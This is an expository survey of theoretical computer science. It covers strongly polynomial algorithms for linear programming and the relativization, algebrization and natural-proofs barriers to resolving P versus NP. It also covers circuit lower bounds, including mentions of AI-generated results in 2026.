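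In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of additions, multiplications, divisions and comparisons is at most a polynomial in the number of entries in the problem, however long the entries are. The numbers that appear along the way must also stay reasonably short. Otherwise an algorithm could start with 3, square it thirty times, and produce a number with over 500 million digits. In 1998 Steve Smale put finding such an algorithm for linear programming on his list of problems for the next century.

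Dadush, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity*, trace the special cases back to Nimrod Megiddo's 1983 algorithm for deciding whether linear inequalities with at most two variables each can all hold at once. Such inequalities are easier to handle because combining two of them to eliminate a shared variable leaves at most two variables. For example, x ≤ 2y + 1 and y ≤ 3z − 2 give x ≤ 6z − 3. With three variables per inequality, the result can have more variables, as when x ≤ y + z and y ≤ u + v give x ≤ u + v + z, which has four. 2SAT and 3SAT differ in a similar way.

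In 1985, Éva Tardos solved another case, sending goods through a network as cheaply as possible when each link has a limited capacity. She rounded the costs to numbers with fewer digits and solved the easier problem. The result can show that a particular link must be empty or full in some cheapest solution of the original problem. Fixing the flow on that link leaves a smaller problem, and the process repeats. The number of repetitions depends on the number of links, not on how many digits the costs have.

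A year later Tardos extended the idea to every linear program whose limits have small whole numbers as coefficients. In the workshop example those coefficients are all 0 or 1, as in "chairs + tables ≤ 8", so the capacities 6, 5 and 8 and the prices 20 and 30 could have any number of digits without adding steps. In 1996 Stephen Vavasis and Yinyu Ye strengthened this result with a method whose number of steps depends on a subtler measure of the coefficients.

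The case with two variables took much longer to finish, because Megiddo's algorithm finds a feasible solution but not an optimal one. In *A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs* (2024), Dadush and colleagues showed how to find an optimal solution when each constraint has at most two variables, or when each variable appears in at most two constraints. The second case includes networks where the amount of flow changes along the way, as when water leaks from a pipe or money is converted to another currency. They cautiously described the result as progress towards understanding the general question.

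### A limit on interior-point methods

Vavasis and Ye's method and the 2024 algorithm are both interior-point methods, which move through the inside of the polyhedron instead of along its edges. They add a penalty that grows near the faces and gradually reduce its weight. As the weight falls to zero, the point that minimizes the objective plus the weighted penalty traces a curve, called the central path, to an optimal solution. Both methods follow this curve in straight steps that stay close to it.

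Xavier Allamigeon, Pascal Benchimol, Stéphane Gaubert and Michael Joswig proved in 2018 that, with the usual logarithmic penalty, no method of this type is strongly polynomial. They built linear programs whose central path bends so often that any chain of straight segments near it needs exponentially many pieces, however the method chooses its steps. In 2022, Allamigeon, Gaubert and Arnaud Vandame extended the result to all the standard penalties (those with a property called self-concordance).

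The theorem resembles a barrier, although it rules out a kind of algorithm instead of a kind of proof. It was also useful. *Interior point methods are not worse than simplex* presents an interior-point method that needs only about n^1.5 times as many steps as the smallest number of segments that can follow the central path, where n is the number of variables. For each special case, the question then became whether a few segments are enough. They are for Tardos's case of small coefficients, and Dadush and colleagues proved that they are for networks with changing flows, which was a key part of the 2024 result.

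OpenAI's algorithm of November 2026 is strongly polynomial for every linear program. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, describes it as deterministic, meaning that it makes no random choices. The theorems on interior-point methods imply that it cannot work just by following the central path. It may draw on Tardos's idea of fixing variables or on another earlier method, but its existence alone does not show that it does. The special cases correctly suggested that such an algorithm exists, but it is too early to say that they led to it.

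Nobody could have predicted from a list of proved cases which of the two general statements was true. But the negative results were of different kinds. Klee and Walkup's polyhedron refuted a statement very close to Hirsch's, while the results on central paths ruled out only one family of algorithms.

### What is left for the simplex method

The failure of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture means that no simplex method that visits only exact corners of the original polyhedron can run in polynomial time in every case, because on the new polytopes even the shortest route is too long. The distorted cubes that Klee and George Minty built in 1972 were a weaker example. Dantzig's rule for choosing edges visits all 2ᵈ corners of these cubes, but a route of at most d edges exists, and a better rule might have found it.

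Steps that leave the edges can avoid the problem. A circuit step may cut through the interior, but only in a direction that an edge could have if we moved the polyhedron's faces without tilting them. *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (2026) proved in February that a polynomial number of circuit steps always connects two corners, however large the numbers in the problem are. So the answer to Hirsch's question, which is no for edges, is yes for circuit steps, up to a polynomial. The theorem shows that short routes exist but does not give a fast way to find them. A strongly polynomial method for finding them would have solved linear programming, which OpenAI did nine months later.

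Practical simplex programs often shift the limits slightly at random, and so walk on a slightly different polyhedron. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025) explains that Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proved in 2001 that a tiny amount of randomness protects the simplex method from its worst cases. Huiberts and colleagues have since shown that simplex methods with these shifts run in polynomial time. Huiberts points out that the shifts provably speed the method up, because the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is false.

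## Relativization: a barrier for P versus NP

The theorems about the central path rule out one family of algorithms for linear programming. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay similarly proved that a large class of arguments cannot settle whether P equals NP. These arguments include the usual forms of diagonalization, then the standard way to show that one class of problems is larger than another.

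### Diagonalization and oracles

EXP is the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. It contains P, and diagonalization shows that it is larger. The proof starts with an infinite list in which every program appears infinitely often. A clock stops the ith entry after nⁱ + i steps on inputs of length n. With these clocks, every entry runs in polynomial time, and the list includes a program that solves each problem in P.

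We now define a program D, whose input is a number i followed by some zeros. D runs program i on this input for up to 2ⁿ steps and then gives the opposite answer. With enough zeros, the input is long enough for program i to finish within 2ⁿ steps. Program 10, for example, may take n¹⁰ + 10 steps, which falls below 2ⁿ once n reaches 59. So for every i there is an input on which D and program i disagree, and D solves a problem in EXP that no program on the list solves.

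An oracle is an imaginary device that answers one fixed type of question in a single step. Formally, it is a set A of strings of 0s and 1s, and the question is whether a string written by a machine is in A. The classes Pᴬ, NPᴬ and EXPᴬ are what P, NP and EXP become when every machine can use A.

Suppose we give every machine in the argument above the same oracle A. D can still run each program step by step, and whenever the program queries the oracle, D makes the same query. So EXPᴬ is larger than Pᴬ for every A. A proof relativizes if it remains valid after this change. This one does because the only fact it uses about programs is that another program can run them. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2003), in *Relativizations. Baker-Gill-Solovay Theorem*, give another example, the theorem that computers can solve more problems if they have substantially more memory.

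The same trick does not directly separate NP from P. An NP machine must finish within one fixed polynomial time bound, so it has no time to run every program on the list. Before 1975, people could still hope that a cleverer version would work.

### Two oracles with opposite answers

In *Relativizations of the P =? NP Question*, Baker, Gill and Solovay (1975) built an oracle A for which Pᴬ = NPᴬ and an oracle B for which Pᴮ ≠ NPᴮ. If a proof that P ≠ NP relativized, it would also prove that Pᴬ ≠ NPᴬ, which is false. Similarly, a relativizing proof that P = NP would prove that Pᴮ = NPᴮ, which is also false.

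Oracle A solves a PSPACE-complete problem. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, because a computer can try the possible solutions one after another and reuse the same memory. A problem in PSPACE is complete if every problem in PSPACE reduces to it in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether a statement such as "for every x there is a y such that for every z …" holds for true-or-false variables. A polynomial-time machine with A can therefore solve everything in PSPACE. An NP machine with A can solve nothing more, because a computer with polynomial memory can still try the possible solutions one by one and work out A's answers itself. So Pᴬ and NPᴬ both equal PSPACE.

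Oracle B is a set of strings, and the problem is to decide, for a given length n, whether B contains any string of length n. This problem is in NPᴮ because such a string proves a "yes" answer and one query to B checks it. Baker and colleagues built B in stages so that every polynomial-time program that can query B gets the answer wrong for at least one length.

On an input of length 20, a program that runs for at most n² steps can query at most 400 of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 strings of that length. We run it and answer "no" whenever it queries one of them. If it outputs that B contains a string of length 20, we leave them all out of B, and the program is wrong. If it outputs that B contains none, we add the first one it did not query. This doesn't change the program's run, so its output is also wrong.

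The next program gets a length above 2²⁰, and so on through the list. The first program cannot write down a string that long in 400 steps, so nothing added later can correct its mistake. This construction is itself a diagonalization.

A 3SAT puzzle with 20 variables also has 1,048,576 possible assignments, but it lists its conditions, and an algorithm can analyze them, as the fast algorithm for 2SAT does. B provides no such conditions, and a machine can only query one string at a time. Baker and colleagues concluded that work on particular natural problems was more likely to show that P ≠ NP than general constructions were.

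### A theorem that an oracle had contradicted

Arguments that fail when machines have an oracle avoid the barrier, but for years complexity theorists had few of them. The most important ones came from interactive proofs, in which a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier who has only polynomial time but can flip coins. Some prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true claim, and no prover may have more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one. IP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have interactive proofs. NP is the special case in which the prover sends one message and the verifier flips no coins.

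It was hard to see how a conversation could show that something does not exist, such as a solution to a 3SAT puzzle. In 1988 Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser built an oracle for which this kind of proof is impossible. To see the difficulty, suppose the prover claims that a set like B has no string of length 20, when it has one. A verifier who checks 400 random strings of that length has about a 0.04% chance of finding it, and a lying prover will not help.

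Around 1990 Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a way to prove that a puzzle has no solution when no oracle is involved, and Adi Shamir extended their method to show that IP = PSPACE. Their method, arithmetization, turns a formula into a polynomial. It uses 1 for true and 0 for false, and replaces "not x" with 1 − x, "x and y" with xy, and "x or y" with x + y − xy. The polynomial agrees with the formula on 0s and 1s, but it also has a value at points such as x = 5, where the formula is undefined. Adding up its values over all assignments of 0s and 1s gives the number of solutions.

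For "x or y" the polynomial is p(x, y) = x + y − xy, and there are three solutions. The verifier can check this total without adding up all the values:

- The prover sends g(x) = p(x, 0) + p(x, 1), which is x + 1. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 1 + 2 = 3.
- The verifier picks a random value for x, say 5, so the prover must now defend g(5) = 6. The prover sends p(5, y) = 5 − 4y, and the verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 5 and 1, add up to 6.
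- The verifier picks a random value for y, say 7. The prover's polynomial gives −23 there, and the verifier works out p(5, 7) = 5 + 7 − 35 = −23 from the formula itself.

If the prover had claimed that the total was 4, it would have had to send a wrong polynomial, such as 2x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. This polynomial agrees with x + 1 only at x = 0. Unless the verifier happens to pick 0, the prover must defend another false claim, and in the last step the verifier checks the final claim against the formula.

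For a bigger puzzle with 20 variables and 100 conditions, the verifier goes through 20 rounds instead of checking a million assignments. Each polynomial the prover sends has degree at most 100, so a wrong one agrees with the right one at no more than 100 points. If the verifier does arithmetic modulo a prime near a billion, it accepts a false claim with probability at most 20 × 100/10⁹, or two in a million.

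The verifier uses the formula only in the last step, and that step does not relativize. If the formula contained a gate that queries an oracle, the verifier would need the gate's value at numbers like 5 and 7, but an oracle is defined only on strings of 0s and 1s.

### Algebrization

The 1975 barrier did not cover arithmetization, so researchers could hope to use that tool on P versus NP. By 2008 they had also combined it with diagonalization to prove circuit lower bounds in ways that avoid both the relativization and natural proofs barriers. Aaronson and Wigderson (2008), in *Algebrization*, then showed that these methods are not enough to resolve P versus NP.

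Aaronson and Wigderson replaced relativization with a stricter test. An extension of an oracle A is a low-degree polynomial Ã that agrees with A on 0s and 1s, and a machine with Ã can query its value at any point. A proof that one class lies inside another algebrizes if it remains valid when machines of the first class have A and machines of the second have Ã, for every A and every extension. For a proof that the first class is not inside the second, the first class gets Ã and the second gets A. The known interactive proofs pass this test because the verifier can query Ã for the gate's value at 5 or 7. Aaronson and Wigderson found that most of the other theorems that do not relativize also algebrize, but they did not check some well-known results, such as those on small-depth circuits.

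No algebrizing proof can show that P ≠ NP. Let A answer a PSPACE-complete problem, as before, and let Ã be an extension of A that a computer can also evaluate in polynomial memory. An NP machine with Ã is then no stronger than a polynomial-time machine with A.

Ruling out an algebrizing proof that P = NP requires an oracle A that a polynomial-time machine cannot search even with the help of Ã. This is harder than with A alone, because one value of a polynomial can contain information about many strings. Juma, Kabanets, Rackoff and Shpilka noticed that if Ã has degree at most 1 in each variable, a single query reveals how many strings of length n are in A, because this number is 2ⁿ times the value of Ã at (1/2, …, 1/2). For "x or y", which is true for three of the four inputs, that value is 3/4, and 4 × 3/4 = 3.

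Aaronson and Wigderson therefore allowed degree 2 in each variable. Suppose a machine asks for 400 values of a polynomial in 20 variables and gets 0 every time. A polynomial with degree at most 1 in each variable has 1,048,576 coefficients, and the 400 answers impose only 400 linear conditions on them. So some such polynomial is 0 at all 400 points but 1 at some string w. Multiplying it by the polynomial that is 1 at w and 0 at every other string gives an extension of the oracle that contains only w. This extension gives the same 400 answers as an empty oracle, so the machine can't tell the two apart, and the 1975 construction in stages works again.

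Similar results hold for most of the central open questions in complexity theory, and Aaronson and Wigderson speculated that answering them would take fundamentally new methods.

### What a barrier does and does not establish

A barrier shows that at least one step of any proof must fail in the setting where the conclusion is false. The other steps can be ordinary. The circuit lower bounds that Aaronson and Wigderson examined, for example, combine one step that does not relativize, a theorem about interactive proofs, with a series of steps that do. But a step that does not relativize may still be too weak, as the algebrization barrier shows for arithmetization. A barrier leaves the question open, and it does not show that a proof must be long or that people are unlikely to find one.

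This makes a barrier useful for checking proofs. If someone offers a proof that P ≠ NP, we can give oracle A to every machine in it. If every step works as well as it did without the oracle, the proof contains a mistake, because the same steps would prove that P^A ≠ NP^A, which is false. Mathematicians can use the Epstein zeta function and Tao's averaged fluid equation in the same way.

People often read more into barriers than this. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Bill Gasarch, who wrote his doctoral thesis on oracles, distinguishes formal theorems from informal remarks that a method cannot be extended. He writes that researchers would really like a proof that no known technique can solve a problem, so that they know to look for new ones. The relativization theorem does not prove this, because it covers only techniques that relativize.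 Gasarch thinks ten years of failure by AI probably would not show that known techniques are insufficient either, because AI may not find every connection between different parts of mathematics, and companies may stop trying.

Others have treated oracles as evidence about which answer is true. Bennett and Gill proved in 1981 that if coin flips decide which strings an oracle contains, P and NP differ relative to it with probability 1. The random oracle hypothesis, which researchers attribute to them, is that whatever holds for almost all oracles also holds without one. Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992), in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, proved that IP and PSPACE differ for almost all oracles, although Shamir had shown that they are equal without an oracle. So Bennett and Gill's result is poor evidence that P ≠ NP.

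Another objection is that oracle results may reflect access to information instead of computing power. At length 20, the polynomial-time program in the example can query 400 strings, while an NP machine's possible solutions cover all 1,048,576. Baker and colleagues knew that their result depends on this, and they considered a different model, in which the oracle's strings are written in order on a tape that a machine must read from the start. In polynomial time, a machine reaches only a short stretch of the tape. Paul Morris pointed out that in this model, if P = NP, then the two classes are equal for every oracle. Building an oracle like B in this model would therefore prove that P ≠ NP.

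This objection weakens any conclusion about P and NP themselves that rests on oracle B, but it doesn't weaken the barrier, because the usual diagonalization arguments remain valid with the usual kind of oracle.

### Work in 2025 and 2026

Aaronson and Wigderson also found a general way to prove algebrization barriers. They split the oracle's answers between two people, with Alice holding those for strings starting with 0 and Bob holding the rest. If the extension has degree at most 1 in each variable, its value at any point is a weighted sum of a number Alice can compute and a number Bob can compute, so they can answer any question about the extension by exchanging short messages. Therefore, if solving a problem requires Alice and Bob to exchange a lot of information, a machine must ask many questions about the extension to solve it.

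*New Algebrization Barriers to Circuit Lower Bounds via Communication Complexity of Missing-String* (2025) uses this connection for Missing-String, the problem of finding a string that is not in a given list. The problem is closely related to circuit lower bounds because a function without small circuits is missing from the list of functions that have them. The paper's barriers apply to such bounds for several classes that involve randomness and exponential time.

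In 2026 diagonalization helped settle an analogue of P versus NP that Leslie Valiant had proposed in the 1970s for computations that only add and multiply. On 23 November Anthropic released a proof that the analogous classes, VP and VNP, differ, and OpenAI released another later that day. Both proofs end with a diagonalization. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) suspects there is an explanation of how they avoid an algebraic version of the relativization barrier, but he could not yet give it.

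Fortnow argues in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the result gives no technique for P versus NP, because computations that only add and multiply may be much weaker than ordinary ones. For example, deciding whether some input makes a simple circuit of logic gates output "true" is NP-complete. The algebraic counterpart, deciding whether a computation that only adds and multiplies produces a nonzero polynomial, is easy with randomness. Evaluating the polynomial at a random point works for the same reason that the verifier's random choices catch a lying prover.

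A month earlier, in October, OpenAI had obtained a result in the opposite direction by refuting the exponential-time hypothesis, the claim that for some c > 0, every method for 3SAT with n variables needs at least 2 to the power cn steps. Its method takes 2 to the power of at most a constant times n log log n/√(log n) steps, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). This is still very far from polynomial time. With base-2 logarithms and a constant of 1, the exponent for a million variables is about 970,000, compared with about 200 for n¹⁰ steps.

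The method also doesn't speed up every NP problem, even though they all reduce to 3SAT, because a reduction can turn a short question into a much larger puzzle. If a question of length n becomes a puzzle with n² variables, even a method that takes 2 to the power √N steps on N variables takes 2ⁿ steps on the original question. For the travelling salesperson problem, the new method gives no improvement. A polynomial-time algorithm for this special case would give one for every NP problem, but a smaller speedup may not carry over.

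P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow repeated, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), his long-held view that P ≠ NP and that neither a person nor a machine will prove it in his lifetime. He says a proof must show that every possible efficient algorithm fails, including every neural network of reasonable size, and he sees no good way to show this. Aaronson disagrees about the timing. His confidence that P ≠ NP fell from 97% to 95% after the October result, then rose to 96% after the proofs about VP and VNP. On 25 November, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof "is not far".

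## Circuit lower bounds and the natural proofs barrier

In the early 1980s, complexity theorists turned to circuits, hoping that arguments about gates could settle P versus NP where diagonalization could not. A machine can only query an oracle, but every gate and wire of a circuit can be examined. Within a few years, researchers proved strong lower bounds for restricted circuits, but then progress stalled. In 1994, Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich identified one reason, the natural proofs barrier.

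### What a circuit lower bound would prove

A circuit's size is the number of its gates. Each circuit has a fixed number n of inputs, so solving a problem takes a family of circuits, one for each input length. We can convert any program that runs for T steps into circuits with at most a constant times T log T gates. So if the size of the smallest circuits for 3SAT grows faster than every power of n, no polynomial-time program solves 3SAT, and P ≠ NP. Such a circuit lower bound would prove slightly more than P ≠ NP, because it would also rule out small circuits that use a different method for each input length.

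Nearly all functions are hard in this sense. There are 2^1,048,576 functions that take 20 bits and output one. If each gate may compute any function of two earlier bits, there are fewer than 2^1,013,000 circuits with 30,000 gates, so all but a tiny share of the functions need more than 30,000 gates. But this count does not identify any particular hard function, and a proof that P ≠ NP needs a hard function in NP.

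The standard method for proving lower bounds on particular functions was gate elimination, which fixes one input to 0 or 1, deletes the gates that become redundant, and repeats. If every round removes at least three gates, a circuit with n inputs must have at least about 3n gates. Norbert Blum proved a 3n bound in 1984, and by 2022 the record was 3.1n. According to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth for Hyperclique* (2026), in early November 2026 nobody had a bound for any function in NP that grew faster than a constant times n. That month, *A (17/7−o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (2026) gave a bound of about 2.43n for 3SAT.

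### Parity at constant depth

Complexity theorists made much more progress by limiting a circuit's depth, the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output, not counting NOT gates. The depth must stay fixed as the input length n grows. The circuits use AND, OR and NOT gates, and each AND or OR gate may have any number of inputs. The test problem was parity, which asks whether the number of 1s in the input is odd.

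The lower bound for parity is easy to prove at depth two. Suppose an OR of ANDs computes parity, and one of the ANDs omits some variable. Flipping that variable changes the parity but not the AND's output, so the circuit is wrong on some input. Every AND must therefore include all n variables, so it accepts only one input, and the circuit needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ ANDs, or 524,288 for n = 20.

In the early 1980s Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser, and independently Miklós Ajtai, proved that circuits of any fixed depth need more than polynomial size to compute parity. They set most of the variables at random and left a few free. An AND with many inputs almost certainly receives a 0, and an OR with many inputs almost certainly receives a 1, so both become constant. The gates that survive depend on few free variables, so we can rewrite each small OR of ANDs as a small AND of ORs. The top AND then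 merges with the ANDs in the layer above, and the circuit loses a layer. Parity restricted to the free variables is still parity or its negation. Repeating these steps would therefore turn a polynomial-size circuit for parity into a small circuit of depth two that computes parity, which is impossible.

Johan Håstad's switching lemma of 1986 gave nearly optimal lower bounds on the size of constant-depth circuits for parity. It concerns an OR of ANDs with at most w inputs each, under a random restriction that leaves each variable free with probability p and sets the others by coin flips. The probability that the result can't be written as an AND of ORs with fewer than t inputs each is at most (5pw)ᵗ. With w = 10, p = 1/100 and t = 20, this is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million, so if a circuit has fewer than a million such parts, some restriction simplifies them all at once. It follows that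 a depth-d circuit for the parity of n bits needs at least 2 to the power c × n^(1/(d−1)) gates, for some constant c > 0, and circuits not much larger than this exist.

Fortnow recalls in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) that as a new graduate student in 1985 he checked every step of Håstad's handwritten manuscript but could not explain the intuition to his adviser, Sipser. He understood the lemma only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante built on a new proof by Razborov. Their version uses compression to show that few restrictions fail to simplify the circuit. Each one that fails has an unusually short description, and there are few short descriptions.

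For forty years nobody had a bound of a better form for any explicit function. OpenAI's October 2026 release gives one at depth three, for a problem in P. Xie reports applying a lemma from its proof to every fixed depth D, which makes the exponent a constant times (n log n/log log n)^(1/(D−1)). Ignoring constants, the exponent at depth three with a million inputs rises from 1,000 to about 2,150. Leslie Valiant showed in 1977 that a depth-three exponent growing faster than n/log log n would give a superlinear bound for circuits of depth log n, a much broader class. For a million inputs, n/log log n is about 230,000.

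### Gates that count

The next restricted class adds gates that count modulo a fixed number. A MOD 3 gate outputs 1 if the number of 1s among its inputs is a multiple of 3. In 1987 Razborov proved exponential lower bounds on the size of constant-depth circuits with MOD 2 gates, and Roman Smolensky extended the method to every prime. His result implies that constant-depth circuits with MOD 3 gates still need exponential size to compute parity.

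The proof replaces the circuit with a polynomial modulo 3. A MOD 3 gate is exactly 1 minus the square of the sum of its inputs, because 1 and 2 both square to 1 modulo 3. An OR gate can be approximated by the square of the sum of a random selection of its inputs. If all inputs are 0, the result is 0. If some input is 1, including or excluding it changes the sum, so at most one of the two choices gives 0, and the result is 1 at least half the time. Combining ten such attempts gives a polynomial of degree 20 that is wrong with probability at most 1/1,024. A small circuit of constant depth therefore agrees with a low-degree polynomial on most inputs.

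No low-degree polynomial modulo 3 agrees with parity on much more than half of the inputs. If the bits are written as 1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1, parity is the product of all n variables. Suppose a polynomial of degree d equals this product on some set G of inputs. Every variable squares to 1, so any product of more than n/2 variables equals the full product times the variables it leaves out. On G, the degree-d polynomial can replace the full product, so every function on G is a polynomial of degree at most n/2 + d. There are 3 to the power |G| functions from G to the remainders 0, 1 and 2, and at most 3 to the power M such polynomials, where M is the number of products of at most n/2 + d different variables. So G has at most M members. If d is small compared with √n, M is only slightly more than half of 2ⁿ, the total number of inputs.

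The argument works because 3 is prime. It fails modulo 6, where 2 × 3 = 0 and the square of a nonzero number need not be 1. Nobody could show that there is a problem in NP that small circuits with MOD 6 gates fail to solve, even when the circuits have only depth three. For more than twenty years, nobody could show this for NEXP either, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time.

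### Circuits without NOT gates

The result that raised the highest hopes was about clique, an NP-complete problem. In Computational Complexity, Fortnow describes it as finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. The circuit has one input bit for each pair of users. Adding a friendship can't destroy a clique, so the function is monotone, meaning that changing a 0 to a 1 in the input never changes the output from 1 to 0. AND and OR gates alone can compute any monotone function. Razborov proved in 1985 that circuits with only these gates need more than polynomial size for clique, and Noga Alon and Ravi Boppana soon raised the bound to exponential. If NOT gates reduced circuit size by only a polynomial factor for monotone functions, P would differ from NP.

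NOT gates can make circuits much smaller. Razborov's proof uses two families of test graphs. Each graph in the first is a clique of k people with no other links, which the circuit must accept. In the second, people are divided into k − 1 groups and each person is linked to everyone outside their own group. The circuit must reject these graphs, because any k people include two from the same group, who aren't linked. Razborov showed that every small monotone circuit makes mistakes on many of the test graphs. The argument uses no other information about clique, so it applies to every monotone function that accepts the first family and rejects the second.

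Éva Tardos pointed out in 1988 that one such function is easy to compute. It uses a number that László Lovász defined for any graph, which always lies between the size of the largest clique and the number of colours needed to give linked people different colours. For five people in a ring, the largest clique has 2 people, the ring needs 3 colours, and Lovász's number is √5, or about 2.24. The number is at least k for a bare clique of k people and at most k − 1 for a graph with k − 1 groups, so it distinguishes the two kinds of graph. Adding links never lowers it, and a computer can approximate it closely enough in polynomial time. So there is a monotone function that has polynomial-size circuits but needs monotone circuits of exponential size.

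The hoped-for step from monotone circuits to all circuits therefore fails. In 1989 Razborov also showed that his method in its original form cannot prove superpolynomial lower bounds for circuits with NOT gates.

Strong enough monotone lower bounds do carry over to general circuits in one special case. On inputs with exactly m ones, a variable is 0 exactly when at least m of the other variables are 1, so a small monotone circuit can replace its NOT gate. Stuart Berkowitz used this in 1982 to show that NOT gates save only a polynomial factor for slice functions, which are 0 on all inputs with fewer than m ones and 1 on all inputs with more. Some slice functions are NP-complete, so a strong enough monotone bound for one of them would prove P ≠ NP. Razborov's proof does not give one, because his bare cliques have very few links and his graphs of k − 1 groups have very many, while a slice function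 varies only on inputs with exactly m ones.

### Three conditions

Razborov and Rudich observed that each successful lower-bound proof for constant-depth circuits singled out a property that the hard function has and that functions with small circuits lack. They called a property natural if it meets three conditions, which refer to a function's truth table, the list of its 2ⁿ outputs.

- Usefulness: no function with small circuits of the given type has the property.
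- Constructivity: given the truth table, a computer can decide whether the function has the property in time polynomial in the table's length.
- Largeness: a noticeable share of all functions have the property, at least 1 in 2 to the power of a constant times n.

The original proof for parity satisfies all three. It uses the property that a function never becomes constant when we fix all but m of its n variables, where m is much smaller than n. Parity has this property because one free variable is enough to change the answer. Random restrictions show that small constant-depth circuits lack it. We can test for it by trying every way of setting each variable to 0 or 1 or leaving it free. For n = 20 there are 3²⁰ ways, about 3.5 billion, which is less than the square of the table's length. Almost every function has the property, so the same proof works for nearly all of them. With n = 20 and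 m = 6, there are about 635 million ways to fix 14 variables, and for each of them a random function is constant on the remaining 64 inputs with probability 2/2⁶⁴. The chance that this happens for any of them is less than one in ten billion.

*The Switching Lemma shows what the Switching Lemma cannot prove* (2026) explains that many proofs do not look natural at first because they use special features of one function, or features that seem hard to compute from a truth table. Researchers can usually still extract a natural property from such a proof, which is called naturalizing the proof.

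The barrier comes from cryptography. A pseudorandom function family is a set of functions that are easy to compute with a secret key but that nobody without the key can tell from truly random functions in a reasonable time. Suppose that a natural property is useful against all polynomial-size circuits. Pseudorandom functions of n bits with a key of n³ bits still have polynomial-size circuits, so none of them has the property. A random function has it with noticeable probability, so testing for the property distinguishes pseudorandom functions from random ones.

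If n = 100, the key has a million bits and the function's table has 2¹⁰⁰ entries. If breaking a function with a k-bit key takes about 2 to the power √k steps, breaking this one takes about 2¹⁰⁰⁰. A test for the property that runs in the cube of the table's length would break it in only 2³⁰⁰ steps, so either the pseudorandom functions are insecure or the property does not exist. Therefore, if strong pseudorandom functions exist, no natural proof can show that a function needs general circuits of more than polynomial size.

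Cryptographers know how to build pseudorandom functions if, for example, factoring large numbers is hard enough. So a natural proof that some NP problem is hard would give a fast way to solve other problems that people believe are hard. *Natural Proofs* (Viola, 2009) points out that the barrier needs no assumption for the discrete logarithm problem, which is to recover an exponent from a power in modular arithmetic. No natural proof can show that this problem is exponentially hard. If it is, it yields pseudorandom functions strong enough to rule out natural proofs, and if it isn't, the claim is false and has no proof.

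In general, though, the barrier depends on an unproved assumption, whereas relativization and algebrization are unconditional. The refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis in October 2026 did not undermine that assumption. The barrier needs only that breaking a k-bit key takes 2 to the power of some fixed root of k, such as the tenth root, and the new method for 3SAT is far slower than that. *The Switching Lemma shows what the Switching Lemma cannot prove* uses the switching lemma to prove a barrier without the assumption, but only for properties that constant-depth circuits can test from the truth table.

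The barrier does not cover every proof. Razborov's clique bound is not large, because almost no functions are monotone, but Tardos's function still prevents the method from extending to general circuits. Diagonalization is not large either, because it builds one function to disagree with every program on a list. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) avoids the barrier by proving bounds on the depth of neural networks that output real numbers, using a number-theoretic property that no truth table of 0s and 1s expresses. The paper warns that this brings Boolean bounds no closer, and that the same theorem for networks with yes-or-no outputs would already be progress on circuits.

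### Lower bounds from faster algorithms

In 2011 Ryan Williams proved that some problem in NEXP has no polynomial-size circuits of constant depth with AND, OR, NOT and MOD m gates, for any fixed m. These circuits form the class ACC0, which includes the circuits with MOD 6 gates that Smolensky's method could not handle. Williams derived the bound from an algorithm that is only slightly faster than trying every input.

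The algorithm decides whether an ACC0 circuit with n variables outputs 1 on any input. Trying every input takes about 2ⁿ steps, while Williams's algorithm takes about 2 to the power n − nᵟ, for some small δ > 0. Andrew Yao, Richard Beigel and Jun Tarui had earlier shown how to rewrite such a circuit as an expression that counts how many of a large set of ANDs output 1, then looks up the result from that count. A computer can evaluate this kind of expression on all inputs together much faster than one at a time. Williams removed nᵟ of the variables by taking the OR of the circuit over all their settings, which makes the circuit larger but leaves fewer inputs to check.

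The rest of the proof is by contradiction.

- Diagonalization shows that some problems with 2ⁿ-step checks have no much faster ones, even when the checker may guess a solution.
- We can turn each question of this type into a 3SAT puzzle with roughly 2ⁿ conditions. The puzzle is too long to write out quickly, but a small circuit computes the ith condition from the number i.
- Suppose every problem in NEXP has small ACC0 circuits. A theorem of Russell Impagliazzo, Valentine Kabanets and Avi Wigderson then implies that every solvable puzzle of this type has a solution that a small circuit describes. Given the number j, the circuit outputs the value of variable j.
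- Guess that circuit. Combine three copies of it with the circuit for the conditions to get a new circuit that outputs 1 on i exactly when the guessed solution violates condition i.
- Use the fast algorithm to check that the new circuit never outputs 1. This takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps, which contradicts the first point.

The proof avoids the known barriers by combining ingredients that each fail on their own. The diagonalization does not rely on a property shared by a large fraction of functions, so the natural proofs barrier does not apply. The algorithm depends on the circuit's internal structure and stops working if we add oracle gates, so the proof does not relativize. NEXP is a huge class, but in 2018 Cody Murray and Williams extended the lower bound to the smaller class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in about n to the power (log n)ᶜ steps, which is still more than NP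 allows.

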